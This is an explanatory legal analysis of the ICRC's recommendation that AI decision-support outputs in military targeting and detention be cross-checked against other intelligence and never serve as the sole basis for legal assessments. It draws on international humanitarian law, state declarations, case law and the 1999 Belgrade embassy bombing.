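# Cross-checking AI outputs against other intelligence in targeting and detention decisions

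## AI recommendations in targeting and detention, and the rule that they be cross-checked

In April 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that nobody in an armed conflict judge an attack or detention lawful based on an AI output alone, and that anyone using such an output check it against other intelligence. This is recommendation 13 of 16 in the annex to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, sent after the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI. Through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states have given the ICRC a mandate to protect and assist people affected by war. The ICRC has also helped develop much of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting.

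Recommendation 13 concerns AI decision-support systems, which combine data and give analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. These systems do not release weapons themselves. Armed forces already use them to propose whom or what to attack. The ICRC describes militaries as still exploring AI for detention, and expects future detention operations to use it in deciding whom to hold.

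The paragraph sets out three separate requirements. Users must assess information from all sources reasonably available. They must not take AI outputs as the sole basis for a legal assessment, meaning a person's judgement that an attack or detention is lawful on the facts known. They must also cross-check the outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence, both for targeting and for decisions on whom to detain or intern (internment is detention for security reasons, without criminal charge). The ICRC's reason is that other information may reveal that an output is inaccurate, incomplete or fails to account for the context.

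Avoiding sole reliance on AI is easier than cross-checking its output or assessing all reasonably available information, and it protects the people targeted the least. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a house after weighing an AI recommendation and a two-line report that the district is hostile. The officer has formally complied with the ban on sole reliance, but has not cross-checked the recommendation, because the report could not have shown it to be wrong. If the strike was not urgent and a drone could have filmed the house within the hour, the officer has also not assessed all reasonably available information.

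### How the wording hardened

The idea appeared on the ICRC's law and policy blog eighteen months before the submission. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023) argued that users should compare any AI output with multiple sources to guard against biased or inaccurate information. They granted that this holds for every kind of intelligence in war, but considered it more pressing for AI because users may find it extremely difficult to verify an output directly. They attributed this difficulty partly to how the software works and partly to how people behave when using it.

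In 2024 the ICRC linked cross-checking to the law in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines its own observations with a study of military decision-support software that it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC wrote that commanders already have an obligation to assess all available sources, and that relying solely on any one output to make a legal assessment is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation". It presented cross-checking itself only as one of several features that designers could build in. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, likewise treated it as something the design of a system should make possible.

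In its report on the challenges facing IHL that same year, the ICRC turned this design feature into an instruction that commanders and users should cross-check AI outputs against all other available intelligence. It considered reliance on one system hardest to defend in attacks planned in advance, when there is more time to look at different sources.

Recommendation 13, from 2025, is firmer still than the 2024 wording. It replaces "unlikely" to meet the standard with "must not", and it covers detention as well as targeting. It is weaker in one respect, because it limits the intelligence to be consulted to what is "reasonably" available. It also refers to AI outputs in general rather than the output of one system. Under the 2024 wording, a commander with two AI systems in agreement could have argued that neither was the only basis for the decision. The 2025 wording leaves less room for that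 argument, though this change may only be a matter of drafting.

The annex is not binding, and the ICRC labels it preliminary and non-exhaustive. Its legal weight depends on how far commanders' existing duties require the same conduct. The ICRC has continued to publish on the subject, most recently in October with *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on decision-support systems.

Guyot and Moyes (2026) go further in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the disarmament group Article 36. They call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules, and they want those rules to keep AI from being even the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Recommendation 13 rules out AI only as the sole basis, so an AI output could supply nine-tenths of the case for an attack, provided that someone has tested it against all other available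 information. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection could gradually weaken as states come to accept probabilities in place of legal assessments.

### What goes into such a system and what comes out

The inputs are typically satellite images, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. The outputs range from description to advice. A descriptive output might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. In an ICRC example of advice, the system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery.

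Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, and always give the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems work on probabilities. Developers train them on labelled examples, and the software then measures how closely new data match the patterns it has extracted. It identifies a missile by its resemblance to objects labelled "missile" in the training data.

The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir, is the main AI targeting platform of the US Department of Defense. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project founded in 2017 that at first used computer vision to sort through drone footage. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, the US command for the Middle East connected the platform to 179 distinct data sources in 2024, and the number has grown significantly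 since.

Computer-vision models scan live satellite or drone video and mark potential targets with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts review and validate the labels. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface. Analysts can also use large language models to ask questions in plain English or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after a dispute in 2026 over permitted uses. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that commanders can have the system draw up target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank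 them by importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes.

Maven makes targeting much faster. According to CSIS, a cell of roughly 20 people using it in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, and a doubling of users from 50,000 since January.

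All of these numbers measure output per person or per day, and none is an error rate. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour, but it gives no accuracy figures. The White House maintained that every target in Iran was legitimate, while news media documented wrecked civilian sites, including a primary school in Minab.

Maven's most important feature for cross-checking is that it merges its sources. Before it, officers consulted eight or nine separate systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, has estimated that 97% of the time went into gathering data, which left 3% for analysis. Putting everything on one map helps with the first demand of recommendation 13, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed systems may offer benefits there. But it also makes it less clear what would satisfy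 the third demand, because an officer who checks the yellow box against the map beside it may be looking at the same feeds twice.

### Why an autonomous weapon is a different case

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a stored target profile. The person who activated it does not choose the particular vehicle or person it strikes, and may not know in advance which it will be. The ICRC explains that this person must therefore judge beforehand whether each strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it operates.

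A decision-support system shows a proposed target, such as a particular house or man, before anyone fires, so a person can still ask what else is known about it. Recommendation 13 depends on that interval. If the user approves proposals as fast as they arrive, the system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon. Under Recommendation 10 in the same annex, AI recommendations must not feed directly into weapons that attack human beings autonomously, an arrangement that would remove the interval altogether.

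Treaty diplomacy has focused on autonomous weapons, with little success. In November 2026 the ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### From a camera to a commander

Three principles of IHL govern any attack, whatever tools the attacker uses.

- **Distinction**: parties may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities.
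- **Proportionality**: an attack is unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions**: those who plan and carry out attacks must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

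US and NATO doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which overlap and loop back in practice. A commander sets objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; they analyse which weapons would work; the commander decides and assigns forces; a unit carries out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Militaries have reportedly used AI tools mainly for target development, weapons analysis and execution.

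Suppose a commander wants to stop reinforcements from reaching the front, and a drone films a taxi on a road behind it. A computer-vision model marks the car and labels it as a vehicle carrying armed men, with a confidence score. An analyst looks at the marked image and accepts the label. The software connects the detection with other data, such as a phone signal that it links to an enemy unit, and moves the car up the target list. A second program then recommends a weapon, and a third may forecast how the enemy will respond. In some armed forces, another program estimates how many civilians the strike would kill. Each program builds on the previous result, so a wrong first label can distort everything after it, a risk the ICRC raises about such linked systems. The commander may finally see only a few lines on a screen, listing the vehicle, its location, an available aircraft and the expected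 number of civilian deaths.

A commander has to decide whether an object is a military objective. Under IHL, it qualifies only if it both makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. The ICRC uses the example of a taxi to show how quickly the answer can change. A taxi that the enemy has requisitioned to drive soldiers to the front is a military objective while it does so. Once the soldiers have got out and the driver has gone back to carrying passengers, destroying it is unlikely to bring any military advantage, and it is a civilian car again, although its shape, heat signature and number plate have not changed.

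A sensor can measure those features, and a model can estimate how closely they resemble earlier examples. Neither can measure "contribution" or "advantage", because both depend on what the enemy is doing, what the attacker is trying to achieve and what the strike would lead to. Some objects are lawful targets because of the enemy's *intended* use of them, so the commander has to infer that intention from cues that no one can list in advance. Proportionality is even harder to measure. A program can estimate civilian deaths, but no formula sets the number at which they become excessive.

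The gap between recognising an object and judging it a lawful target is narrower in some cases than in others. An enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, so correctly identifying one answers most of the legal question about the tank itself, though not about the people standing next to it. For tanks, radar stations and warships, the judgement arguably follows almost automatically from the recognition, and AI recommendations are easiest to defend in these cases. Even so, the example output about the tank combines several claims. Identifying the vehicle as a tank is a matter of recognition, but establishing that it belongs to the enemy requires other information. The claim that it poses a threat is an evaluation, and the claim that artillery is the best response is advice. The output gives a single figure of 85% for all of these claims, and a commander who reads it as the probability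 that the attack is lawful has misread it.

In detention decisions, the authorities can meet and question the person concerned. Whether to hold someone, and for how long, depends partly on age, health and other individual circumstances, and the ICRC believes that only human authorities can properly make that decision.

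## The duty to assess all reasonably available information before an attack

For attacks, the law behind recommendation 13 comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible ..." that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. The article does not list required checks or set the number of sources a commander must consult.

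Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object to make an effective contribution to military action must presume that the enemy is not.

About 175 states have joined the Protocol. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The treaty therefore does not bind the US or Iran in the war that began in 2026, or Israel in Gaza.

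These states must still follow customary international law, the rules that states generally observe because they consider them legally binding. The ICRC lists the duty to verify as Rule 16 in its study of customary IHL. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, also considers it likely to be customary, in civil wars as well as wars between states. However, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, call the customary status of the doubt rules unsettled. They point out that the ICRC's study has no separate rule on doubt and supports the idea only in its commentary on other rules.

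In July 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department had previously denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, although it did forbid attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". It also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, but maintained that the law still allows commanders to act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of what they know. The Manual gives the department's view, which other parts of the US government do not necessarily share.

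### "Feasible", "reasonably" and "available"

When they joined the Protocol, many states declared how they understood these articles. Their declarations differ on what information a commander's decision should rest on. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces them on its page *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

| State | Information that counts |
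|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Ireland, New Zealand | Information from all sources that is "reasonably available" at the relevant time |
| Canada | Information reasonably available at the relevant time, and nothing that came to light afterwards |
| Australia, Italy, Netherlands | Information from all sources that is available at the relevant time |
| Germany | All information available at the relevant time, without hindsight |
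| Austria | Information "actually available" at the time of the decision |
| Belgium | Relevant information then available that it was feasible for the commander to obtain |

These texts mostly protect commanders, because they rule out blame for facts that nobody could have known. But the British, Irish and New Zealand governments also assume in their versions that a commander assesses information from all sources, and recommendation 13 uses almost the same words. On this point, the ICRC is asking these governments for little more than what they already describe as normal practice. No state has objected to these readings. The only objections on the register, from Argentina and Mauritius, concern British claims to territory.

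"Feasible" has the most settled meaning of the three terms. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain all define it as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if the benefit of saving civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, more danger to the attacker's own troops or a greater chance that the target escapes. Most rules of IHL do not allow this weighing. A state cannot argue, for instance, that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects has become too burdensome to observe.

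Checking a house by drone is plainly feasible if the drone could film it within the hour and the people inside are not expected to leave, but not if a rocket crew in the garden is about to fire. Feasibility is harder to judge when operations move fast. A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day, as US forces did in Iran, has little staff time for any one of them and could argue that one more check was impracticable. Wolf's analysis suggests an answer, because he applies the duty to the choice of method as well as to each individual decision. On this view, a commander who chooses a faster method still has to consider whether it was feasible to use a slower one that would wrongly flag fewer civilians.

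None of the declarations defines "reasonably". In ordinary legal usage it refers to what a sensible person in the same position would do, so it limits how hard a commander must look. A commander need not find a report held in a foreign archive when the attack is an hour away, but cannot ignore a nearby colleague who knows the district. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the word is still missing from the revised US Manual's passage on available information. The Manual refers to good faith, which is a test of honesty, whereas reasonableness is also a test of care. An officer who sincerely believed a poor report and never thought to question it could be acting in good faith but not reasonably.

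The word "available" causes the most trouble because the declarations do not settle how far a commander must go to get information. Under Austria's wording, only information the commander had seems to count. Belgium also includes information the commander could feasibly have obtained. In a large military, the decisive fact may be in another agency's files or in the memory of someone who has since changed jobs, and it is debatable whether such a fact was available to the commander.

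Geairon, an independent legal researcher, argues in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that AI systems do not change the legal rules but do change what a decision-maker can foresee, and so raise the level of diligence the rules require. A week of drone footage that no staff could have watched in time may become reasonably available once a program can search it in minutes. On this view, a commander with a powerful AI system has to consult more information than one without it.

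### Weighing information and looking for more

A commander could satisfy a duty to weigh information by reading the file carefully, but verifying a target demands more because the file may be wrong or incomplete. On this point, international lawyers mostly cite the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

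The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) describes the obligation as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about possible targets. They must also direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to use and how.

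These duties fall on different people at different times. A pilot with two minutes over the target can do little more than compare the view from the cockpit with the briefing. The planners who chose the target a week earlier could have requested new images or called someone who knew the town. Only senior commanders and the agencies that serve them can keep maps and databases up to date in the years before a war. A commander with ten minutes cannot fix a database neglected since 1996, but the commander's lack of time does not excuse the state that neglected it.

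Wolf concludes that attackers must take every feasible precaution at each stage, from deciding which kinds of people and objects are lawful targets to finding the particular person or building. Wolf imagines a force that carefully studies the evidence on a factory and correctly concludes that it is a military objective. To protect its pilots, the force then orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby. If the duty covered only the first stage, careless identification could lawfully undo that analysis.

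The duty continues after the order to attack. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The United Kingdom understands this to apply only to people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack, so an analyst who discovers the mistake has to reach one of them in time.

The ICTY committee also reasoned that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. That seems right when judging a whole system, since any system will sometimes fail. But it is a weak defence of a particular strike, because Article 57 requires attackers to verify the objectives they are about to attack. A good record elsewhere would not excuse a planner who skipped an easy check on one house.

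### Why the law disregards hindsight

The duty to verify concerns a commander's conduct, because a commander can act only on what it is possible to know when deciding. A commander who attacks recklessly has broken the duty even if the attack happens to hit an arms depot and no civilian dies. If tribunals judged attacks by their results, they would acquit this commander and condemn a careful one whom the enemy had deceived.

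The best-known precedent is the Hostages case, which a US military tribunal decided at Nuremberg in 1948. In late 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to lay waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The threat proved much smaller than he had feared. The tribunal convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because he could honestly have concluded from the situation as it appeared to him that military necessity justified the destruction. Under what lawyers call the Rendulic rule, commanders are judged by the situation as it appeared to them at the time. The case concerned the destruction of property, but the principle applies easily to verifying targets too.

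By itself, the Rendulic rule could reward ignorance, since a commander who gathers little information is more likely to make an honest mistake. The ICTY closed much of that gap in its 2003 judgement against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available. They applied a similar test to the shooting of individuals, requiring the prosecution to show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

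A commander's compliance with this duty is judged against what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position, with the same information and under the same time pressure. This standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. But a reasonable commander makes reasonable use of the information, so a commander who left a contrary report unread on the desk cannot plead ignorance of its contents.

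### How certain must an attacker be?

No treaty specifies how certain a commander must be before an attack. When an AI system attaches a figure such as 85% to a recommendation, the commander has no legal threshold to compare it with, even if the figure measured the right thing.

Read literally, the doubt rules would prohibit an attack whenever any doubt remained. Hardly any military lawyer reads them that way, because targeting almost always involves some doubt. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, the US delegation warned that a soldier whose life was at risk could not be expected to presume that a doubtful building was civilian. W. Hays Parks, a former US military lawyer, later complained that the rule put the whole burden on the attacker. Earlier editions of the US Manual added that defenders might exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians, which would put civilians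 in more danger.

Several parties to the treaty have narrowed the rule. The United Kingdom applies it to people only where "substantial doubt" remains and where it would not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation about the safety of its forces. According to Nasu and Watts, Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Under that approach, an attacker may act with more doubt about someone who seems to be planting a bomb on a patrol's route than about a suspected financier asleep at home.

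Nasu and Watts also note that Article 52(3) uses the word "presumed", but that for people the drafters deliberately replaced it with "considered", partly so that soldiers could understand the rule more easily. In their view, Article 50(1) was only meant to stop soldiers from shooting first and asking questions later, and does not require them to treat everyone as a civilian until they find proof to the contrary. They also read the presumption for objects narrowly, as concerning only an object's *use* and excluding means of transport, which are not normally devoted solely to civilian purposes. On that reading, the taxi from the earlier example might get no presumption, although its driver and passengers would still benefit from Article 50(1).

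Some critics object that the 2023 US text goes further than the treaty, because its presumption applies whether or not there is any doubt. A lawyer who has advised US commanders objects instead, in the practical concerns instalment of Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, that the Manual does not specify how certain commanders must be to overcome the presumption. Both criticisms have some force, because the new text gives commanders a stricter starting point but leaves open what evidence is enough to overcome the presumption.

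A manual on air and missile warfare prepared at Harvard University takes a middle position. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object for military purposes, the attacker may strike only with "reasonable grounds to believe" that the object has become, and remains, a lawful target. Those grounds must be based on all the information reasonably available to the commander at the time.

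This formula is the most useful of these because it makes the degree of certainty depend on the search for information. Otherwise, a commander could avoid doubt by not looking. The British declaration does the same, although states usually cite it for its leniency. It refers to substantial doubt "still remaining" after the commander has assessed the information from all sources reasonably available, so a commander who never made that assessment cannot rely on the higher threshold. The disagreement about certainty therefore affects recommendation 13 less than one might expect, because even the British rule requires the commander to consult the other sources first.

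### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring between 15 and 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 metres away.

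Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering explained the mistake to the Chinese government that June, in a presentation published as *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. CIA director George Tenet gave Congress much the same account in July (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). China rejected the explanation. According to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, a joint investigation by the newspapers *The Observer* and *Politiken* concluded that the attack was deliberate. The account below is the US version.

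Unusually, the CIA had proposed the target. It knew the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps staff consulted showed the procurement agency. An intelligence officer therefore took three buildings with known addresses on a street about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. Soldiers use this technique to estimate the position of distant objects, but it is far too rough for aerial bombing. Three CIA meetings reviewed the proposal without discussing how the officer had found the building, and later reviewers could not tell from the target file that the location was an estimate.

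Staff then checked the location against several databases, including a list of buildings that NATO was not to hit. All of them gave the embassy's address from before 1996, some four miles away, because the agencies had not built the databases independently. Reviewers at the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet only with what a mapping analyst had entered in the database, which Tenet called "a circular process". Satellite images showed no flag or other sign of an embassy.

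The correct address was in the Belgrade phone book, on the list of diplomats and in a US intelligence report from 1997. American officials had visited the building. One intelligence officer, who had come across the proposal by chance, remembered reading that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked location. On 4 May he telephoned a colleague at the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his suspicion. He then left for a training course and returned on 7 May to find the building on that night's target list. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way, and the staff there thought he meant that the building belonged to the same agency and was still a legitimate target.

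If only information that the commanders actually had counts as available, the senior officers who approved the strike have a good defence, because their databases agreed and nobody had told them about the doubts. The defence is much weaker under the British or Belgian wording. About three weeks passed between the work on the target in mid-April and the attack, and Tenet himself conceded that reviewers should have consulted the people in the CIA and the Defense Department who knew where the embassy was.

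Pickering defended the planners by arguing that nobody preparing to strike a procurement agency would have thought to ask where the Chinese embassy was. He was partly right, because the phone book would have helped only someone already thinking about embassies. But the planners had good reason to check whether the agency was in the building they had marked, and at least one person in their own government had information about that.

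The deeper failure was in the system for gathering information. Both officials admitted that the agencies had long given database maintenance a low priority, and Pickering added that places to avoid ranked below military targets. Out-of-date lists of protected sites are a standing defect that could have led to the same mistake at any embassy that had moved, even though NATO struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days with very few errors. Tenet's defenders could cite that record, and the ICTY committee considered such records relevant. The doubt rules did not help, because nobody who approved the strike had any doubt. Even the presumption in the 2023 US Manual might have made no difference, since the information they had indicated a military objective.

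The ICTY committee found that the building was clearly a civilian object, but recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation. It did not hold the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. Amnesty International (2000) reported that the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the committee's recommendations on the whole campaign.

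This does not mean that the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target. The committee was looking for crimes, and under the tribunal's law an unlawful attack is a crime only if the attacker acted intentionally or recklessly, not just negligently. A state can breach its duty to take precautions without anyone committing a crime. The committee also worked almost entirely from public documents and tended to assume that NATO's explanations were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, it received only a general reply. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the victims' families. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

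The committee's reasoning about wrong information from another agency would also protect a commander who relied on faulty software supplied by another agency when approving a strike. That protection would be weaker if the commander had ignored earlier warnings that the software made such errors, because doing so could amount to recklessness.

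## What it means to rely on a machine output alone

The ban on treating an AI output as the "sole basis" for a legal assessment could be aimed at three failures. Suppose an AI decision-support system marks a warehouse as a rocket store and recommends an air strike. The officer might press "approve" without asking whether the strike is lawful, which critics call rubber-stamping. Or the officer might think hard about military advantage and civilian deaths, but know nothing about the warehouse except what the system shows. Or the officer might read a message in the file from an aid agency saying that it keeps flour in the building, but approve the strike anyway, assuming that the system has already taken the message into account.

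The wording of recommendation 13 best fits the case of an officer who thinks carefully but has only the machine's output to go on. The ICRC wrote that outputs must not be "the sole basis for information to make legal assessments". This presupposes that someone is making an assessment, and requires them to base it on more than the output. Rubber-stamping is a more basic failure, which the ICRC addresses separately in its submission when it says that IHL requires individuals to make legal determinations and that computer outputs must not displace them.

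Elsewhere the ICRC treats failing to think about an output and failing to look beyond it as the same failure. It describes a person who attacks "based solely" on an output as a "human rubber stamp", in contrast to someone who considers all the information reasonably available. This is a little unfair to an officer who thinks hard but works only from the output, because that officer can still notice that the system's own casualty estimate makes the strike disproportionate, and refuse it. The remedies also differ, because a rubber-stamper needs time and the authority to refuse, while the other officer needs more information.

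The officer who read about the flour still based the decision on the output alone, so the ban applies even though the file contained other information. The officer also fell short of Recommendation 13's other demands, because reading a message is not the same as assessing it or checking the output against it. This conduct fits the ICRC's description of automation bias, which is relying on a machine even when other available information may call its output into question.

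A person can give information proper weight and still reject it. The officer might discount the message because it is eight months old and last night's images show men unloading rockets. A useful test is whether any message from the aid agency could have stopped the strike. If the officer would have approved the strike whatever the agency had written, the output was still the sole basis for the decision. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because careful and careless officers leave the same two documents and signature unless someone recorded the reason for rejecting the message.

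The ban applies only to legal assessments. An analyst may rely on software alone to decide which video to watch first or where to send a drone, because neither choice commits anyone to an attack.

### The argument for the rule

The ICRC explains the ban in half a sentence. With the law behind it written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before an attack, IHL requires a person to assess all the information reasonably available about whether the attack is lawful.
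2. An AI output does not contain all of that information.
3. Some of the missing information could show that the output is wrong or incomplete, or that it fails to account for the context.
4. Therefore, a person who judges an attack lawful on the output alone has not done what the law requires.

The legal premise rests on the duty to verify targets and on the declarations states made when they joined Additional Protocol I. The factual premise, that an output leaves information out, is nearly always true. A label and a confidence score omit most of the data that produced them, and software can process only what someone has recorded and connected to it. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the first sign of a mistake came from an intelligence officer who remembered something he had read.

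The law demands all reasonably available information, and the output lacks some of it. These two premises don't establish that the officer has fallen short, because the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do, and a reasonable commander can skip a tenth photograph of the same roof. The argument also needs the claim that the missing information could expose an error. A possibility is enough, because nobody knows whether a report matters before reading it. The officer can only compare the chance that it matters with the time it takes to read, and when a mistake would kill the people in a building, even a small chance justifies several minutes of reading.

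Even a system that was right 99 times out of 100 would leave out information that the officer has a duty to look at, so none of this shows that AI outputs are unreliable.

### IHL sets no minimum number of sources

A tank crew may fire at an enemy tank based only on what the gunner sees, and no military lawyer would object. Additional Protocol I does not require more than one source. A critic may therefore ask why a single AI output can never be enough.

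The best reply is that the duty is to look for reasonably available information, not to have a minimum number of sources. The crew used what was reasonably available in the few seconds it had. If it had just heard over the radio that farmers were towing away abandoned tanks in that sector, it could not have justified ignoring the message by saying that one source is sometimes enough. Likewise, a commander with a single informer's tip and an hour to spare would have to use that time to look for other information. Stewart and Hinds accepted this in 2023 when they wrote that comparing sources matters for every kind of intelligence.

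The main difference between AI and the gunner is that AI is harder to question. A commander can ask the gunner what he saw and how far away it was, and can judge whether he is tired or frightened. The ICRC warns that a user of machine learning may find it difficult or even impossible to understand why the system produced a particular output. If the commander cannot question a source, comparing it with others is one of the few ways left to test it.

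The critic is still partly right. The law sometimes allows an attack based on a single source, but the ban on relying solely on an AI output has no exceptions, so it cannot simply be a restatement of the law.

### Outputs that already combine many sources

A commander who follows a system like Maven, which merges many data feeds, could argue that its output already meets the demand for other sources because it draws on more intelligence than any staff could read.

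The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) is a report by the Secretary-General that reproduces the views of 31 states and the European Union. The Netherlands' submission welcomes networks in which many users share data and so create "single sources of truth". The passage is about links between armed forces, aid organisations and local governments, not about approving targets. But when the Netherlands joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders should decide on information from all sources, and an officer who believes that one system holds the truth has little reason to check others.

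The problem with the argument is that the software combines the intelligence, but the law requires a person to assess it. A commander who sees only "rocket store, 85%" cannot tell whether the figure reflects forty sources in agreement or one blurred image that outweighed the other thirty-nine. The ICRC therefore asks developers, in recommendation 2 of its annex, to let users see how much weight the system gave to each dataset and how current the data are. A commander who checks this information, watches the drone footage and notices that the phone intercept is three weeks old is no longer relying on the output alone.

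The objection is partly right. A system that combines many sources can make the rule easier to follow, provided that users check the sources behind its output. But this check catches only some errors. A user who watches the drone footage can see that the software misread it, but can't learn from it what was in a report that the system never received. Sources with a common origin also tend to share mistakes. Norway told the United Nations that AI could cross-check information to detect disinformation. This might well expose planted evidence, but the user would then be relying on another AI output.

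### When the system is better than the analyst

Several states told the United Nations that AI could make fewer errors than people do. If they are right, cross-checking could do harm, because a commander might trust a worse source over a better one.

Suppose a system examines 1,000 buildings, half of them military and half civilian, and classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 500 as targets, of which 450 are military and 50 are civilian. An analyst then checks the flagged buildings against other intelligence. The analyst is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

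| Flagged buildings | Military | Civilian | Share that is civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst agrees with the system | 315 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Analyst disagrees | 135 | 35 | 21% |
| All | 450 | 50 | 10% |

If the commander lets the analyst overrule the system, the staff will classify 350 of the 500 buildings correctly instead of 450. Extra evidence improves a judgement only when the person judging weighs it correctly, and the analyst's opinion deserves much less weight than the system's. Even when the two disagree, the building is military about four times out of five.

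But the commander should consider whom each kind of mistake harms, not just how many answers are correct. Striking every flagged building would destroy 50 civilian ones. Striking only those the analyst agrees are military would destroy 15, though it would spare 135 military ones. A better option than either is to order a second look at the 170 disputed buildings. A disputed building is more than four times as likely to be civilian as an undisputed one, so even a mediocre analyst can help by showing where another drone flight would do the most good.

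Weak evidence is dangerous when a commander uses it to *add* targets. Of the 500 buildings the system did not flag, the same analyst would call 170 military and be wrong about 135 of those 170. Recommendation 13 does not distinguish between using a check to cancel a strike and using it to justify one. The doubt rules in Additional Protocol I do, because they resolve doubt in favour of civilian status. A commander who applies both would let a weak source raise doubts about a target, but would want much stronger evidence before attacking a building the system had not flagged.

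All of this assumes that the commander knows whether the system is the 90% source or the 70% one. The commander can know this only if someone has compared past outputs with what was really there. Recommendation 16 calls for after-action reviews that examine how reliable outputs were in context.

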